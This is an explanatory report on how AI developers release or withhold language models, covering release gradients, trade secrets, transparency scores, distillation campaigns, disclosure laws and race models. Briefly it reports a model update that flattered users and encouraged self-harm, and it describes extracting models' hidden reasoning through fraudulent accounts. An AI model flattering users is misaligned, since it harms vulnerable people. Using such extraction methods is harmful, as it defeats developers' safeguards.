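# Competition, Secrecy and Shared Norms for Releasing Language Models

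## What does it mean to release a language model?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This enables it to write, answer questions and, when connected to other software, act on a computer. Releasing a language model means making it, or part of what it takes to build it, available outside the company that made it. The word covers acts as different as publishing a technical paper about the model and putting the finished model on the internet for anyone to copy.

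Developers withhold models, or the methods for building them, for two main reasons. Rivals can use them to compete with the developer, and strangers can use them for fraud, propaganda or computer crime. Much of the writing on the subject uses the wider term "foundation models", which covers general-purpose models, including those that produce images. The arguments about release are largely the same for language models and this wider group.

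### The parts of a model

The most important part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission, study its inner workings, and change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Weights are stored in ordinary but very large computer files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to work out what running the model costs.

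Producing the weights takes training data, code that prepares the data and runs the training, and a great deal of computing power. Simpler, separate code runs the finished model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the material around a model by how it helps outsiders. Test results and records of how the developer gathered its data help people judge the model's risks. The training code, the exact settings and a paper on the training process help people build a copy. Training data belongs in both groups, since a researcher can search it for bias and nobody can reproduce the model without it. The usual reasons for withholding material that helps people judge risk are privacy, consent and intellectual property. For material that helps people copy the model, they are competition, intellectual property and misuse.

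An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this is usually wrong, because the developer does not release the training code and data. Someone with only the weights can use and modify a model but cannot check what went into it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 survey, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). None of them came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

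### What, to whom, when and how

Early discussion tended to treat release as a yes-or-no matter. Sastry (2021), in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, objected that there might be "a vast and underexplored design space of release options" between the two. A year later, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divided the decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. The paper focused on access for researchers and set commercial products aside, but the questions apply equally to products.

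Under "what", they separate direct assets, which let an outsider use an existing model, from indirect assets, which help an outsider understand how a model came about or build a new one. In the most guarded kind of direct access, the developer runs a test on a researcher's behalf and reports the result. This gives the developer close oversight but makes its staff a bottleneck, and it rules out research that needs back-and-forth with the model. Access through an application programming interface (API) is less guarded. An outsider's own software sends requests to the model over the internet and receives its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can watch the traffic and cut a user off, which makes this a form of "structured access", meaning use under controls that the developer can enforce and revoke. The least guarded option is to share the weights themselves,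 which permits work that an API does not, such as inventing new methods of fine-tuning. As a middle option, a developer can let researchers work on the weights inside a computing environment that it controls.

The indirect assets are the paper, the code, the training data and the computing power for a new training run. A paper can count as a release because, if it has enough detail to reproduce the model, it is almost as useful to a well-funded reader as the model itself. Liang and colleagues raise this possibility but say that in practice a paper alone is not enough for full reproduction. They cite Meta's published logbook of its own training run as an indication of how much else is involved.

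On the question of "to whom" a model should be released, Liang and colleagues describe concentric rings of access, an idea borrowed from how companies roll out software. The inner ring is made up of colleagues the developer knows and trusts, the middle ring of people who answer a public call and are approved, and the outer ring of everyone else. People in the outer rings are less trusted but more diverse, and diversity is useful because no single organisation can foresee all the ways a general-purpose model may fail or do harm. Liang and colleagues are most interested in the middle ring and propose a review board to manage entry to it.

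When to release a model depends partly on the model itself, including how it does in safety tests, and partly on outside circumstances, including what other models people can already get. The proposal is to release in stages, each adding either assets or recipients, and to attach conditions to each stage so that none begins merely because a set date has arrived. After release, a developer should maintain the model as it would maintain software, with a public channel for users to report failures and notice to users when it changes or withdraws the model.

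A recent case shows why the answers need dates. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Between those dates, an outside testing firm had already scored the model but nobody could download it, so the question of whether Moonshot had "released" it had no useful answer.

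### A scale from closed to open

Solaiman arranges the release options along a gradient, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open. As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study more, but the developer can do less about harmful use. The table below adapts the gradient, treating paper-only and restricted release as separate steps.

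| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Read how the model works and how well it performs | Google's PaLM (2022) | No, readers keep what they have learned |
| Restricted release | Use the model after the developer has approved them | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch (2020) | Yes, while the weights stay with the developer |
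| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's app or website | ChatGPT | Yes |
| API access | Build the model into their own software, sometimes fine-tune it | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Yes, though users keep the answers they have received |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Fully open | All of this, and inspect or repeat the training | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

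The scale is a little untidy because it combines four questions in a single line. Solaiman places staged release near the closed end, but a staged release moves along the scale over time. A developer can in principle restrict who gets access to an app, an API or a download, but restriction works worst for downloads because, as Solaiman notes, approved users can pass the files on. Classifications also differ. BLOOM, a model that more than a thousand researchers built together in the BigScience project, is fully open in Solaiman's scheme, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses.

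A model's place on the scale also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making something available and making it accessible. By their figures from early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone cost about $200,000. Tom's Hardware reported that the newer Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more chips, so most people who have the weights cannot run them. They can rent computing power or pay another company to host the model, but then they depend on a provider again. A closed model with a well-designed chat interface may give more capability to more people, including malicious ones, than a downloadable model that needs a small data centre.

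A developer can turn a proprietary model into an open-weight one at any time, but it cannot reverse an open-weight release once people have downloaded the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The admission carries some weight because the paper's co-author Z.AI, a Chinese company, releases open-weight models itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the asymmetry with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month,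 the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but this does not remove the copies people have already saved.

On the scale from closed to open release, the steps that a developer can undo are in the middle, where it supplies a service. At the closed end, a paper that reveals a training method is as hard to take back as a set of released weights, even if far fewer people can act on it.

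### From openness to closed weights

OpenAI has moved along the scale from open towards closed. When it began as a non-profit, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their "papers, blog posts, or code" and to share any patents with the world. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI made the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, free to all. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse, and eventually published the full weights. It kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model only through an API, at first to approved customers in a private trial, and reviewed each application before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the training method and the make-up of the data, so by then the company was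 also withholding most of the indirect assets. Other companies had moved in the same direction. In 2022 Google and its sister company DeepMind released only papers on their largest models, and Microsoft gave API access to a selected group of academics.

Open releases continued alongside, at first mostly from groups founded to make them, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. Meta joined them with OPT-175B in 2022. In February 2023 it offered the weights of Llama to approved researchers, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. By July Meta was letting anyone download Llama 2. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with open-weight models, then Google with its Gemma family, and in August 2025 OpenAI with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The gap between these models and the best closed ones has narrowed. NDTV's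 *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026) reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag as the number of days between a closed model's score and the first open-weight model to reach it. On 3 December 2026 it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's new Ergo 177 days behind.

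### Commercial advantage, misuse and control

In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing it openly. Sales would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were too large for most people to run, so an API would reach more small businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of an API, whereas it could not adjust an open release that proved harmful. Three years later, the GPT-4 report made the case against openness in one clause, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

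Such decisions are hard to judge because commercial advantage and fear of misuse usually lead to the same choice. A company worried about harm would be expected to keep its model closed, and so would a company protecting its revenue. Björkegren notes that some observers pointed out that secrecy began at about the time the models became worth money. That timing fits the commercial explanation but hardly refutes the safety one, since a model that is more useful to customers is likely to be more useful to criminals too. There is better evidence that the safety benefit of an API is real, whatever the motive for choosing one. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

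People have cases like these in mind when they say that a developer "loses control" of a model it has released. Here the phrase means that the developer can no longer decide who uses its model or for what, and often cannot even find out. In AI safety, it can also refer to a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

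## Why do developers keep their models secret?

A company that trains a language model spends most of the money before it sells anything, but copying the model costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and then one cent of computing power on each answer. A rival that obtained the weights could sell answers for slightly more than a cent and make a profit. The developer would have to match that price and would never recover its billion. Language model developers protect themselves mainly through secrecy, whereas drug companies and film studios, which face the same problem, rely on patents and copyright.

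Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's stock-market prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, but that figure probably includes contracts Anthropic has only planned or can still cancel. Not all of this pays for training, since the same chips also run the models for customers, but Anthropic owes the committed money even if demand is low.

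The models developers spend this money on quickly become outdated. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, and open-weight models are only months behind. A secret therefore doesn't have to last long to be useful. If rivals need an extra half-year to work out how a developer built a model, the secret has lasted for most of the time the model earns money.

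But developers have ways to keep customers besides secrecy. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was building chips and data centres as its "moat", Semafor reported. Rivals can't copy a data centre by reading a paper, so the more a developer's lead depends on hardware, the less it should lose by publishing.

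### Trade secrets, patents and copyright

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as limiting access and making staff sign confidentiality agreements. An EU directive of the same year sets a very similar test.

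The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, obtains it by deception or breaks a promise of confidentiality, but not someone who discovers it independently or works it out by taking apart a lawfully obtained product. If two companies independently develop the same training method, both may use it, and either may publish it and end the secret for both.

A patent on a method would stop even someone who discovered it independently from using it, usually until 20 years after the application. In exchange, the applicant has to publish enough detail for a skilled person to repeat the invention, which is what a developer wants to avoid. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which rules out many purely mathematical methods. Enforcement would be difficult anyway, because outsiders can't see how a rival trains its models.

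Copyright covers the code that a developer's engineers write but not the method it carries out. Copyright is also a poor fit for weights, because a computer calculates them and US law protects only what human authors create. Lawyers disagree about whether engineers' choices in setting up a training run make them authors of the resulting weights. Trade secrecy avoids these problems by covering methods, data and weights alike. It also needs no registration and has no fixed end.

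Trade secret law gives companies a reason to say little. A developer that sent its training details to any researcher who asked might later fail to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. It can still share the details under a confidentiality agreement, so the law discourages publication much more than outside review.

This protection can harm other people. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes US courts that denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software whose output helped convict them. The article predates today's language models and mainly concerns discrimination by simpler algorithms used in hiring, credit and policing. But people harmed by a language model face the same difficulty, because they have to show what went wrong inside a system that its owner may keep secret. Katyal doubted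 that governments would act soon and proposed, among other remedies, stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Trade-secret law has worked better in court against individuals who leave with files than against rival companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain source code and other secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it described misconduct by the departing employees and not by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file an amended one.

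### What developers guard, and why

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to hide from an outside evaluator. The weights come first, because they contain the whole value of a training run. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that hackers or its own staff could steal the weights.

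Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep a model's architecture (its internal structure) and training methods secret, because good ones save computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves three times in two years, so a company using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as one with the latest methods to reach the same result. The same reason applies to how a model uses computing power while answering, which has become another source of better performance.

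Developers have more mixed motives for hiding training data. Some of it is expensive, particularly the human judgements of model answers used in fine-tuning. Some comes from sources that rivals cannot use, such as Facebook posts for Meta or YouTube videos for Google. A dataset may also contain private or illegal material that would do harm if published. A developer that lists the books it trained on gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, and Bucknall and colleagues count defence against copyright claims among the reasons for secrecy. Anthropic settled one such case, brought by authors, for $1.5 billion.

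Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, but developers usually show customers only the answer or a summary of the working. The full text is useful to anyone training a competing model because it contains the steps as well as the result. Developers also keep secret how their safeguards work, because people can evade a filter more easily if they know exactly what it looks for. These details would also help rivals, since good safeguards make a model easier to sell.

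Besides protecting inventions, secrecy could hide differences between the model a developer submits for testing and the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could have an incentive to submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one, and that vagueness about versions would make the switch hard to detect. They don't accuse any company of having done this.

### The GPT-4 report

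Withholding such details became much more conspicuous in March 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had described GPT-3's architecture in its paper on that model. In the GPT-4 report, the company disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model, except that it was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that its training data came from public and licensed sources. One graph shows how accurately OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs. It gives the computing power of those runs only as fractions of GPT-4's, such as a thousandth or a ten-thousandth, so readers cannot tell how much any of the models used.

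OpenAI did not rank its two reasons, competition and safety, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, did. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that Sutskever told Fortune magazine the company was silent mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, once models had abilities that could easily do great harm. This is unusually direct evidence about motive. It comes from one interview about one model, but Sutskever had no obvious reason to make OpenAI sound more commercial than it was.

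In a less noticed part of the report, OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. So even in 2023 the company accepted that it could share details with some outsiders while keeping them from the public.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what companies withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of university researchers has published since 2023. Each edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its training data. A company earns a point for disclosing enough information, even if the information is unflattering. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, using 34 indicators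 on what goes into building a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it afterwards. Two team members judged every indicator separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The three scores don't measure the same thing, so they don't establish that openness improved and then collapsed. In 2024 companies prepared their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public material, and those companies scored about half as much on average. The list of companies also changed, and included Chinese developers for the first time.

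The questions also became harder. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to name the specific abilities it had trained for. The 17-point fall therefore reflects a stricter test and a different group of companies, as well as any real loss of openness.

Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta had stated the type and number of its chips, but later gave only the type and the total hours of use. Of the nine companies scored in both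 years, seven scored lower in 2025. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever. It even published the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the main training run. The next two companies, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, also sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know how a developer made its model because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can answer nearly every question, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because OpenAI and Google would want few of the secrets behind a $10 million model.

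The large American developers had similar scores: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. On the 34 indicators about building the model, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three points. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the best-known developers of open-weight models, averaged about 30.

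Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information on 27 indicators, that it was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It didn't mention safety, although it presents itself as a company founded to make AI safe. Google gave different reasons for different questions. It feared that details of its data would help people plant harmful material in future training sets, and that disclosing a model's total cost would expose confidential business information. It also argued that exact figures for computing power could help both competitors and "bad actors" to reconstruct its approach.

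### Distillation

Each answer a developer sells reveals something about its model, and others can use those answers to train their own models through distillation. Someone who wants to improve a weaker model, the "student", gets access to a stronger one, the "teacher". They write many prompts that exercise a particular ability, such as coding, and collect the teacher's replies, including the written-out reasoning if they can get it. They then fine-tune the student to produce similar replies. Alternatively, they can have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades to guide the student's training. Both methods can give the student some of the teacher's valuable abilities without access to its weights, and for far less than those abilities originally cost to develop.

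Distillation is in itself an ordinary and legal technique, which developers use to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies bought access from resellers who spread the requests over many accounts.

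Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek's alleged campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and 13 million to MiniMax's. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour, though outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's claim about who was behind the accounts.

The US government has since taken the companies' side. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described deliberate campaigns by entities based mainly in China. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation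 the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the coordinated extraction, the misuse of accounts and the evasion of controls.

By then, distillation campaigns often targeted models' hidden reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun in early July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that the operation peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI linked its core to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded and was unsure whether a single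 group had made them all. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. Independent researchers also found ways that summer to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The methods stopped working after the researchers told the companies about them.

There is good evidence that large-scale extraction took place, but much less evidence of how far it explains the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic says these models' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. But the number of exchanges doesn't show what a student model learned from them, and 150,000 exchanges is not many. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's account as corroboration of Anthropic's, which it is to some extent, but both companies compete with the developers they accuse and benefit if Washington restricts those developers.

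Trade-secret law is awkward to use here, because a customer who receives an answer has not stolen a secret, and the law allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully. A company can more naturally complain about false identities and broken terms of service, which are the violations Anthropic alleges. Hidden reasoning probably has a stronger claim to trade-secret protection, because developers encrypt it and work to keep it from customers.

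Developers have responded by hiding their models' reasoning from customers, checking the identity of some users and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They also share what they find with rival developers, as Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes.

### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators have started to demand some of the information that companies withhold, and each law treats trade secrets differently. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. The law makes no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that forced publication would take its property without compensation by destroying the value of its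 secrets, and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

California's SB 53, which covers the safety of frontier models, allows more secrecy. Developers must publish certain safety documents but may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The developer first decides what counts as a secret, but that decision could later be checked against the full version.

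The EU's AI Act deals with the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by asking for less detail. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Act's preamble says the summary should take account of trade secrets. The official template therefore asks for the main categories of data and, for material collected from the web, a list of the most heavily used sites rather than every page. The duty began to apply in August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. Wan and colleagues expected the summaries to raise scores on training data, where companies have disclosed least in every edition of their index. Most of the Act's other documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

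### Is safety a pretext?

Critics of closed development often say that companies cite safety to hide commercial reasons for secrecy. This charge is too broad to be true or false as a whole, because companies withhold many different things. It is easier to judge item by item, by asking whether publishing each one would help a rival, an attacker or both. An "attacker" here is someone who wants to use a model for harm and could not train a frontier model from scratch. The answers in the table are judgements based on the motives that Bucknall and colleagues and the companies describe.

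| What the developer withholds | Would it help a rival? | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, it saves the whole cost of training | Yes, the attacker can remove the safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Yes | Very little without the money to train a model |
| Amount of computing power | Somewhat | Hardly at all |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Somewhat, by showing where to plant harmful material |
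| Hidden reasoning | Yes, as material for distillation | Sometimes, if it contains what the answer left out |
| Workings of the safeguards | Somewhat | Yes |
| Cost and energy use | A little | No |

Even a company with no competitors would have safety reasons to withhold its models' weights and the details of their safeguards. Safety explains very little of the secrecy about cost, energy use and computing power. Google argues that such figures could help "bad actors", and it may be right, but those actors would also need a large data centre. Safety explains some of the secrecy about training data, but fear of copyright suits probably explains more than fear of sabotage does.

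A defender of secrecy can object that the table separates rivals from attackers when the two groups overlap. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers could pass what they extract to military and intelligence services, and that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. If so, a rival is also an attacker, or supplies one, and every training method becomes a security matter. Much of the disagreement is about this point. The argument has some force for methods that would give a hostile government a much stronger model. But if it covered anything that might help a foreign company, it would justify withholding almost everything, including information that developers have published without evident harm. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed what hardware it used and how long its final training run took. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google,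 describe how they protect their weights from theft, which one might expect them to guard more closely than their electricity use.

A good reason for keeping something from rivals and attackers does not justify keeping it from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators often need what developers most want to hide, such as a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what it could do if misused. They think that secure hardware and cryptography could let an evaluator run tests without taking anything away or showing the developer the test questions. Without such arrangements, outsiders have little evidence about what a model can do. When Google limited its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected cybersecurity workers in autumn 2026, the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) pointed out that the published test results came from Google itself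 and that hardly anyone else could check them.

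## Does competition make developers less careful?

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up. A model may earn most of its money within half a year, so the delay is expensive and very likely affects how carefully companies work. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, and most research on it is theoretical.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how competition could make developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winning team's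 precautions affect these probabilities.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. For companies, one can think of enmity as the share of the prize that the loser misses.

Suppose there are two teams and both know both capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

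s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If the leader has capability 0.8 and the follower has 0.5, then at enmity 0.5 the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. At enmity 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

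If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ), so small leads are more common than large ones. The average risk is the integral of (1 − Δ/e) × 2(1 − Δ) from 0 to e, which is e − e²/3. This gives 2/3 at enmity 1 and 5/12 (about 0.42) at enmity 0.5, matching the paper's general formula. With five teams instead of two, the risk at enmity 1 rises to 5/6, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival.

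### Is it dangerous to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know, and found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
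| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the top row, both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is enmity. But the team also runs the extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = 1/(2e), which is 0.5 when enmity is 1, and 1 (complete safety) when enmity is 0.5. Teams that know both capabilities respond to the actual gap between them instead of averaging over possible gaps. If they are nearly level, the leader has to drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 are on average only a third apart.

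This is a weak argument for corporate secrecy. A secretive developer still knows its own progress, so if every developer is secretive, they are all in the middle row. That is no safer than full disclosure at enmity 1, and it is less safe at enmity 0.5. Secrecy does help in some versions of the model. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, the risk at enmity 1 is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy otherwise, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

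No company can reach the top row by keeping secrets, because it would have to be ignorant of its own abilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly, and outsiders publish rankings of them. The result also depends on what companies know about how capable their rivals are, while trade secrets mostly cover how those capabilities were built. In its GPT-4 report, for example, OpenAI published test scores but withheld its methods.

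### The assumptions behind the result

In the race model, the most capable team is certain to win and only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed both assumptions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and added "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. When luck plays a large part, a team gains little by cutting corners, and even teams that know they are close stay careful. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. Accurate information can also reassure a team that wrongly believes it is behind. *Information in risky technology races*, a plain summary of the work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, points out that the leading AI companies were publishing their results while still investing heavily in safety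 research, which the older model doesn't predict. It also warns readers not to rely too much on any single model, including the one it describes.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every firm equally. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, their model gives every firm a payoff of zero after one. This assumption fits a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry, but it fits fraud or harassment much less well, because the victims are mostly outsiders and the developer carries on. For harms of this kind, a real company would have less reason for caution than a team in the model.

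The teams also choose their safety level once, for a race with one finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the better of their models gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, full-speed racing is no longer stable, and self-interested firms can hold back without a government telling them to. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

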